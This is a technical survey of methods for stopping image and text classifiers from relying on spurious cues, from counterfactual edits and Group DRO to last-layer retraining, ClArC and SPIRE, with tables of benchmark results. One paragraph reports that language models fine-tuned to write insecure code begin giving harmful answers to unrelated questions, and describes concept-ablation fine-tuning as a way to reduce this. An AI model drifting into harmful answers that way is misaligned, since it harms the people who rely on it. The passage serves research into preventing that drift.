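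They proved a version of this for a linear model in which the cue is as informative as all the core features together. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core features' combined strength, training with the edits produces a larger error on data where the cue no longer predicts the label than training without them.

Their experiments with real rewrites show the same problem. Each model in the table trained on 1,400 examples, and the columns show its accuracy on different kinds of edit.

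| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it on negations by 14. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category includes many kinds of change. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on text from other sources rose.

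Narrow edits can also strengthen a cue. In ordinary inference data, pairs containing "not" are often labelled as contradictions, and this link was stronger in the rewritten data. On test pairs with a negation but no contradiction, a model trained on the rewrites scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues also found that rewrites made a model worse on negation.

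One response is to allow larger changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate looser rewrites of reviews, with more varied wording. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on minimal edits written by people.

### Templates that break a heuristic

A developer who knows the shortcut can write a template and generate counterexamples in bulk. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that predict that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. BERT predicted that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor", and it scored 0% on examples that swapped subject and object in this way. BERT's training data had 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that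 contradicted it.

The researchers added 30,000 examples from 30 templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and BERT then did well on new sentences from those templates. To check whether it had only memorised the patterns, they withheld some templates from training. BERT handled several of these well, but it scored 0% on examples where the first sentence was passive and the second followed from it. The training set still contained passive examples where the second sentence didn't follow, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

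In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) got broad improvement from far fewer examples. They added 1,215 examples made by swapping the subject and object of sentences from the training data. BERT's accuracy on cases where the word-overlap rule fails rose from 28% to 73%, and its accuracy on ordinary data stayed at 84%. Randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help, so the content of the examples mattered.

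Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the new examples. On sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "the judge behind the manager", it rose from 41% to 89%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT had already learned about sentence structure from general text, and that a few examples were enough to make it use that knowledge for inference. If so, how varied the corrections need to be depends partly on what the model has already learned. On passive sentences, accuracy reached only 13%, and adding passive examples instead of swaps gave 1%.

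## Retraining with labels that say where the cue is present

Labelling cues takes less work than making counterexamples, because the annotator only records whether an existing example contains the cue, rather than editing or writing new inputs. For the X-ray classifier, the cue label and the diagnosis together determine an image's group, so a developer can change how much each group counts in training. The labels also help the developer find how the network represents the marker internally, then remove that representation or penalise the network for using it.

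### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 20 minority images in the simplified dataset have little influence. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

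min over θ of [ max over g of (average loss on group g) ],

where θ stands for the network's internal numbers and g for a group.

Suppose the marker rule gives 98% probability to whatever diagnosis the marker suggests. A lung rule is right 90% of the time in every group and gives 90% probability to its answer. If the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, the two rules compare as follows:

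| Rule | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 3.91 |
| Lungs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The marker rule has the lower average loss, so ordinary training favours it. Group DRO favours the lung rule.

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight and repeat three steps:

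1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network on the example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

If η = 0.1, the groups start with equal weights, and the losses stay at the marker rule's values, the two minority groups would have seven-eighths of the total weight after five updates to each group. In practice, the losses change during training, and the weights change with them.

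Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that later work has often reused. Waterbirds contains photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's sex. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, and the cue is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

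| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When training ran to full length, Group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to memorise the minority examples, and every group reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data. Once every group's training loss is low, the Group DRO objective has little further effect. If training stops early, the network cannot fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. Ordinary training then fits the minority groups poorly, which Group DRO avoids. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image datasets.

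Small groups are also the easiest to memorise, so a low training loss on them is weaker evidence that the model will do well on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. Combined with the stronger penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

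A simpler method gives every group a fixed, equal weight, regardless of how hard the group is to learn. With careful tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while Group DRO scored 77.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a cue label for every training image and normally trains the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper correction called Deep Feature Reweighting. It relies on the structure of most classifiers, in which many layers turn an image into a list of internal features and the last layer adds those features up, with a weight for each, to score every class. The method works as follows:

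1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without cue labels.
2. Take a smaller set of images that do have cue labels, preferably ones the network has not seen. Keep the whole of the smallest group and discard images at random from the others until all groups are equal in size.
3. Run these images through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Throw away the old last layer and fit a new one to the recorded features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
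5. Repeat with other random balanced subsets, ten in all, and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced set, the marker is equally common among sick and healthy patients, so giving it weight doesn't improve the new layer's predictions. Fitting the layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

Balancing by discarding images is wasteful, since it would keep only 40 of the 1,000 images in the simplified dataset. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, which is to keep every image and weight it by n/|G|, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the image's group. Each minority image would then count 100 times and each majority image about twice. The two approaches are equivalent with unlimited data.

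The method can work only if the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy on mixed backgrounds was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the backgrounds.

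The next table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The one not described above is CivilComments, where a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is the mention of a demographic group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
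| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four. Overall accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, as expected when a model stops relying on a cue that usually works.

### When the last layer is not enough

The networks in that table started from weights trained on large general collections of images or text, so they may already have had good features for birds and sentences before they saw the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch. The cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image, and the core feature was a harder picture in the bottom half. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting the last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy that the core feature allows.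 When the cue always matched, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. A network can therefore learn too little about the core feature for refitting to work when the cue is perfect and the core feature is much more complicated.

Even a network with useful features may need changes before its last layer. Image classifiers often rely on an object's texture more than its shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can also discard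 important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets by fitting the new classifier to features selected from all layers.

Retraining can also have little effect when the smallest group is tiny. In four of the five datasets that Delzer and Bender used, that group had eight training images, so the balanced set had 32. They had trained their networks from scratch, and most had memorised these images and already classified all 32 correctly. The loss was close to zero before retraining began, so the last layer barely changed. Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, and they expect that unseen images would have worked better. The method did help with their follicle slides, where each group had 93 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on the balanced set.

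Unseen images would not remove the risk of overfitting, because a last layer with thousands of inputs can find chance patterns in 32 examples. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, analysed this trade-off in a linear model. Training on a large unbalanced set teaches the model the cue, and training on a small balanced set teaches it noise. They replace the features x of many examples in the large set with

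(1 − s)x + s x′,

where x′ comes from an example in the balanced set and s is between 0 and 1. The best value of s was in between, and it rose as the cue in the large set became more reliable. Mixing across classes can also spread a cue to classes where it never appears. When CivilComments lacked non-toxic comments about one demographic group, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative.

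### Spreading a few judgements over a dataset

These methods need cue labels for whole training or validation sets. SpRAy's clusters can provide these labels automatically, but the labels are least reliable for minority groups. When Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to portraits where a watermark was the cue, it assigned 30 images to one minority group, but only six belonged there. In the portraits where sex was the cue, they found no usable clusters.

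Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, instead ask people whether the network looked at the right part of an image, and they ask about only a few images:

1. A program computes a Grad-CAM map for every image and uses it to weight the network's internal features, so that the features of the highlighted area dominate.
2. It compresses the weighted features to two numbers per image. Images end up close together if they look alike and the network attended to similar things in them.
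3. It divides the images into clusters and picks the one nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. People answer yes or no for each of these images. An algorithm spreads the answers to neighbouring images, giving every image a probability that the network's attention was correct.
5. The program drops images where attention was probably wrong. It sorts the rest by what the map highlights, which should be the core feature, and by what the map leaves out, which should be the surroundings. It then samples a subset in which each kind of core feature appears in varied surroundings.
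6. The developer trains a model on that subset.

The table shows how many answers SLIM used and the worst-group accuracy it reached. Group DRO had a cue label for every training image.

| Dataset | Answers | Share of training images | Ordinary training | SLIM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 | 2.5% | 62.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 200 | 0.12% | 47.7% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
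| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 120 | 0.7% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 66.8% |

Crowd workers took about 4.5 seconds per answer on Waterbirds, so one person could give all 120 answers in nine minutes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.2% with 60 answers, and collecting more than 120 improved it little.

Workers also gave consistent answers about attention. Xuan and colleagues had separate groups of 60 workers judge either attention or the cue in the same 120 bird pictures. On average, 94.6% of workers gave the most common answer about attention, compared with 81.9% for the cue. On a dataset of objects in unusual contexts, the figures were 95.1% and 70.1%, but the cue question there had more than two possible answers, which makes disagreement more likely.

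Spreading cue labels directly to similar images would probably work less well. Stromberg and colleagues note that a trained network places images of the same class in tight clusters, so an image's neighbours usually share its class. Networks do not form separate clusters for groups within a class unless their training uses group labels. SLIM uses attention weighting to try to build a space in which neighbours do share the relevant property.

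SLIM inherits the weaknesses of attribution maps, and Xuan and colleagues say that it overlooks cues such as colour and lighting. It also needs images on which the biased network attended to the right thing, and there may be few of these if the network relies on a marker in almost every image. The size of the final subset also matters a lot, as increasing it from 10% to 12% of the Waterbirds training images lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 82.3%.

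### Ranking a class by its cues

A few judgements can also be enough to rank all the images in a class by how strongly they show its cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) did this for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because the internal features of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, software selected the five features that contributed most to the class score. Annotators looked at the five images that activated each feature most, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated what the feature detects, and decided whether the feature was core or a cue.

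This took 5,000 judgements about pairs of classes and features, and it identified 630 cues in 357 classes. One cue for otters was rippling water. Wang and colleagues then gave each image a score,

spuriosity = average over the class's cue features i of (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where rᵢ is how strongly the image activates feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. An otter surrounded by water scores high and an otter on land scores low. The score works as a graded cue label, and the annotators only had to look at a handful of images per class to produce it for all of them.

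Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the low-ranked images. To correct this, they retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each of the 357 classes, and stopped once the accuracy gap was below five points. This narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

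The final gap is not independent evidence of success, because the same features were used to rank both the training and test images, and training continued until the gap was small. A cue missing from a class's five selected features would not affect the ranking.

The rankings also showed that 63.8% of the cues for one class were core features of another. Flowers, for example, are a cue for monarch butterflies and a core feature of daisies. A car body is a cue for the class "car wheel", yet models were 54.2 points less accurate on wheel images where the cue was strong, probably because they labelled many of them as cars. Removing such a cue from a network altogether could therefore make the network less accurate on other classes.

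### Finding the direction of a cue

Cue labels can also guide changes to the network's internal activity. At each layer, the network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If the network represents the marker at that layer, images with and without it tend to lie in different parts of that space. A *concept direction* is a vector that points from the images without the marker towards those with it.

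Delzer and Bender describe two ways to compute it. One is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction. The other uses the formula

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the activations and q is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not. For a yes-or-no label, this is simply the average activation with the marker minus the average without it. The formula is less sensitive to noise, and it usually gave better corrections in their experiments.

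The comparison should use images with the same diagnosis. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the marker adds 4 to the first while pneumonia adds 2 to the second. Among pneumonia patients, the average difference between marked and unmarked images is (4, 0), the marker's true effect. Across the whole simplified dataset, 98% of marked images show pneumonia but only 2% of unmarked ones do, so the difference becomes (4, 1.92) and includes most of pneumonia's effect. Comparing only pneumonia images avoids this, but it leaves just ten unmarked images to average.

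### Removing the direction or penalising its use

The ClArC methods (Class Artifact Compensation) use this direction to correct a trained network. Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz.

Here v has length 1, multiplying by I leaves a vector unchanged, and z is the average activation of images without the cue. The first term removes the part of the activations that lies along the marker's direction. The second adds back the amount typical of unmarked images. If a marked pneumonia image has activations (5, 3) and unmarked images average (1, 3), the step changes them to (1, 3), and later layers process the image as if it had no marker.

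Sometimes the projection is enough without further training. If the developer fine-tunes the network afterwards, the layers before the projection have to stay fixed. Otherwise they could start to represent the marker in a different direction, which the projection would not remove.

Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, changes the training loss instead:

L = prediction loss + λ (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)².

The gradient ∇ₐ measures how the network's output f responds to small changes in the activations, and multiplying it by v gives the response to the marker. This resembles the input-gradient penalty but acts on a concept instead of marked pixels, so it can target a colour cast or a patient's sex. The vector m has one number per class, and setting a number to zero leaves that class uncorrected. A developer could therefore penalise flowers as evidence for a butterfly while allowing them as evidence for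 a daisy. P-ClArC, by contrast, removes the direction for every class.

Both methods work best when the directions of the cue and the core feature are perpendicular. If the directions overlap, which researchers call entanglement, correcting one damages the other. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the projection shortens the infection's effect on the activations to √(1 − c²) of its original length. A very strong RR-ClArC penalty forces the output's gradient to be perpendicular to v, so for a gradient of a given size, the largest possible response to infection shrinks by the same factor.

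| Overlap c | Infection signal that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 31% |

Later layers can amplify a weakened signal, but they amplify the noise with it.

Overlap can also come from a poor estimate of the direction. If the ten unmarked pneumonia patients happen to have mild infections, the estimated marker direction will include disease severity. The correction will then remove part of the core feature and leave part of the marker. Delzer and Bender had only eight such images in most of their datasets, but both methods still usually raised average group accuracy.

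Choosing the layer is difficult as well. For images where the cue was background brightness, P-ClArC worked best directly after the first convolutional layer. For portraits where the cue was sex, the best layer differed between two samples of the same data. RR-ClArC was even more sensitive to its settings, including λ, for which Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses no cue labels. It learns a set of directions from unseen examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class, then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the label. This reduces annotation work, but nobody decides whether a direction represents a cue or a core feature.

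### Judging features inside a language model

People can make that decision by inspecting a model's internal features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on a classifier that labelled short biographies as belonging to a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Without any female professors or male nurses, neither Group DRO nor last-layer retraining on a balanced set was possible.

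The classifier took as input the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues broke these down with sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable theme, such as female pronouns. The researchers selected the 67 features that they estimated had the most effect on the classifier's answers. One researcher read passages that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to a person's profession. SHIFT sets those 55 to zero whenever the classifier runs. The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

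| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Removing random features made no difference, so the human judgements account for the gain. Retraining helped even though the data still linked gender to profession, presumably because the classifier could no longer use most of the gender information and had to make better use of what remained. The conditions were favourable because there was a single obvious cue, which the researchers already knew about. Entanglement can also occur here, since one feature might respond to both nursing and women.

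Whereas SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned a shortcut, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts while a language model is being fine-tuned. They find candidate directions in the model's activations with either sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They then read text that strongly activates each direction and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, a projection removes these directions from the activations, so the model cannot lower its loss by using them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

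Their main test concerned a broader kind of unwanted generalisation than reliance on a cue. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the selected directions during fine-tuning, without changing the training data, made such answers about ten times rarer and did not worsen performance on the coding task. The researchers also applied the method to two multiple-choice tasks in which a cue accompanied the right answer during training.

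## How corrected models perform on new data

A corrected X-ray classifier can be tested on several kinds of new data, and good results on one kind do not guarantee good results on another.

| New data | In the X-ray example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples, cue balanced | Unseen patients from the training hospitals, with the marker on half of each diagnosis | The model works when the marker carries no information |
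| Fresh examples, cue reversed | The same, but with the marker mostly on healthy patients | The model works when the marker misleads |
| Same cue, another form | A marker with a new shape or in a new corner | The correction covers more than the exact pixels that the expert marked |
| Another site or dataset | A hospital that supplied no training images | The model does not depend on other quirks of the training hospitals |
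| Another task | The network's features reused to detect collapsed lungs | The correction carries over to a different diagnosis |

The balanced and reversed tests reweight the same group accuracies. Suppose a corrected classifier is right on 95% of majority images and 75% of minority images. It scores 94.6% when minority groups make up 2% of the test, 85% when they make up half, and 75.4% when they make up 98%. The uncorrected marker rule scores 98%, 50% and 2% on the same three tests.

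Most studies test corrected models only on new examples from the same source as the training data, and either balance the groups or score them separately. Tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and the digits with grey squares all work this way. Some text studies use test data that differs more from the training data. McCoy and colleagues withheld whole sentence templates from training, which tests the same cue in another form, and Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review models on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

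### Five corrections on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under conditions a hospital might face, with few images and a cue that nearly always matches the label. Four of them (last-layer retraining, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC) need cue labels and received perfect ones. The fifth, CFKD, adds edited images that a teacher has checked. For each dataset, all five started from the same biased network.

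Delzer and Bender reused the tasks and cues from Bender and colleagues' 2025 comparison: squares, smiles, blond hair, rat follicles, and tissue slides from the Camelyon17 collection, where each hospital's images have their own colour cast.

Every dataset except the follicle one had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and came in two versions. The symmetric version had groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, the same sizes as in the simplified X-ray dataset. In the asymmetric version, one class had 250 images with the cue and 250 without, and the other was split 490 to 10. Each minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset kept its natural mix of 1,507 images, with 117 in the smallest group.

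The table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on fresh test images from the same sources.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
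| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
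| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across the nine rows, average group accuracy rose by a mean of about 4 points with last-layer retraining, 7 with Group DRO, 11 with P-ClArC, 14 with RR-ClArC and 19 with CFKD.

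Last-layer retraining barely changed the symmetric Squares network, which was one of the networks that had already memorised their balanced sets. Delzer and Bender add that a network may separate features as simple as brightness best in its early layers, which this method does not change. On the follicles, where the balanced set was larger, last-layer retraining improved performance by ten points.

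Group DRO updates every layer and uses all the training images. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but average group accuracy reached only 61.3% because the network became less accurate on the majority groups. CFKD did much better on this dataset, probably because it adds new minority images instead of reusing the same few.

CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Some edits changed the cells and others changed mainly the colour, as they should, but judging whether an edited slide shows cancer requires a pathologist's knowledge. Last-layer retraining, Group DRO and P-ClArC, which all need less computing than CFKD, raised the average to between 81% and 82%, while RR-ClArC left it almost unchanged at 75.1%.

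Corrected models can also do poorly on one group despite a good average. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD averaged 78.7% but got fewer than half of the images right in its worst group. On symmetric Smiling, the best method reached only 51.2% in the worst group, about the same as guessing.

CFKD's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Bender helped to invent the method and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods never received. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on Squares, where the human's decisions improved the network, but less than the trained teacher's did. CFKD also raised accuracy in that paper when the cue and label were uncorrelated, so part of its gain must come from something other than breaking the link between them. Bender and colleagues suggest that it corrected the network's reliance on other, unknown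 cues.

Scores for the same method can also vary widely between the two papers. Last-layer retraining scored 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 one, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both. A gap of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Replacing true cue labels with automatic ones

A hospital would rarely have perfect cue labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The second column of the table below shows what share of the images SpRAy assigned to a group belonged there, for the group where it did worst. The other columns show average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's.

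| Dataset | Lowest label accuracy | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 82% | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98% | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 65% | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
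| Follicles | 63% | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never found usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and someone who didn't might have settled on the wrong clusters. SpRAy sometimes grouped the tissue slides by a black bar covering part of the image, and often grouped the hair portraits by background colour.

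SpRAy's labels lowered average group accuracy by a mean of one to four points, depending on the method, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 7. Label errors can't explain all of this, because P-ClArC lost nine points on asymmetric Squares even though at least 98% of the labels were right in every group. Delzer and Bender attribute much of the variation to how they chose the final models.

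### Choosing a model with two images per group

Each correction has settings that a developer must choose. For the four methods that use cue labels, the researchers kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. In a symmetric dataset, the validation set has groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 images. Each minority image is half of its group, and each group is a quarter of the score, so one minority image moves the score by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a majority image.

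The choice of version therefore depends largely on four images. A version that is right on only half of all minority cases still has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. For P-ClArC, the researchers tried 13 positions for the projection, two classes for computing the cue's direction and two formulas for it, giving at least 52 combinations. If all 52 versions were right on only half of minority cases and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one got a perfect minority score would be about 97%. A version that is right on 90% of minority cases would get at least one of the four images wrong 34% of the time. Real versions share many errors, so the 97% is only illustrative, but trying more versions makes a perfect score by luck more likely.

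The results show the same problem:

- **Blond, asymmetric.** The validation set favoured placing P-ClArC's projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 6.
- **Follicles.** With the other formula for the cue's direction and the same settings otherwise, P-ClArC would have scored 81.1% on the test instead of 76.6%.
- **Smiling, symmetric.** With SpRAy's labels, the version of RR-ClArC that ranked first on validation scored 57.0% on the test. The version that ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best version with true labels.

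In the last example, a good correction was possible with poor labels, but the validation set failed to identify it. Group DRO has fewer settings to search, which probably helped make its results steadier. CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead of cue labels in this step.

More minority images in the validation set would help every method. If the true accuracy in a group is 75%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 31 percentage points with two images and 4 with 100. A hospital with a limited budget might do better to spend it on finding these images than on trying more settings.

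### Tennis rackets in other photograph collections

A test on a different dataset is more demanding, because many things besides the cue can change. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) ran such a test on an object-detection network in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They trained the network on COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlines around the objects. It found the tennis racket in 86.6% of racket pictures that also showed people, but in 41.2% of those without people.

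SPIRE starts by running many cue-swap tests, in which it covers one kind of object and counts how often the prediction for another changes. Hiding the people changed the racket prediction 63% of the time. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects, SPIRE found 29 where the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. Some of these patterns were negative. For example, a cat made the network less likely to report a tie. A person can then decide which patterns are spurious.

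SPIRE repairs a shortcut by adding edited images until the cue no longer predicts the label. Suppose the training data contains 90 images with a racket and people, 10 with only a racket, 410 with only people and 490 with neither. Rackets appear in 18% of the images with people and 2% of the images without. SPIRE takes images that show both and makes 80 copies with the people covered and 80 with the racket covered. Rackets then appear in 90 of the 580 images with people and 90 of the 580 without, or 15.5% of each group.

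The second set of copies also prevents a new shortcut. SPIRE covers objects with grey boxes, and if it covered only people, every image with a box would contain a racket. With both sets, half of them do. The developer then retrains only the part of the last layer that scores rackets, which worked better in Plumb and colleagues' experiments than retraining the whole network.

They corrected all 29 patterns together and then tested the network on two other collections, UnRel and SpatialSense, without training it on either. Both contain objects in unusual surroundings. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the network ranks images that contain an object above images that don't. The corrected scores are averages over eight runs.

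| Test images | Uncorrected | Corrected with SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original mix | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, cue balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The gain of 2.4 points on UnRel is larger than the standard deviation between runs (1.3 points), but the gain of 0.4 on SpatialSense is smaller than its standard deviation (0.5). A competing correction, which splits the network's features into two halves, scored 39.6 on UnRel and 18.6 on SpatialSense, so a correction can also make a model worse on another dataset.

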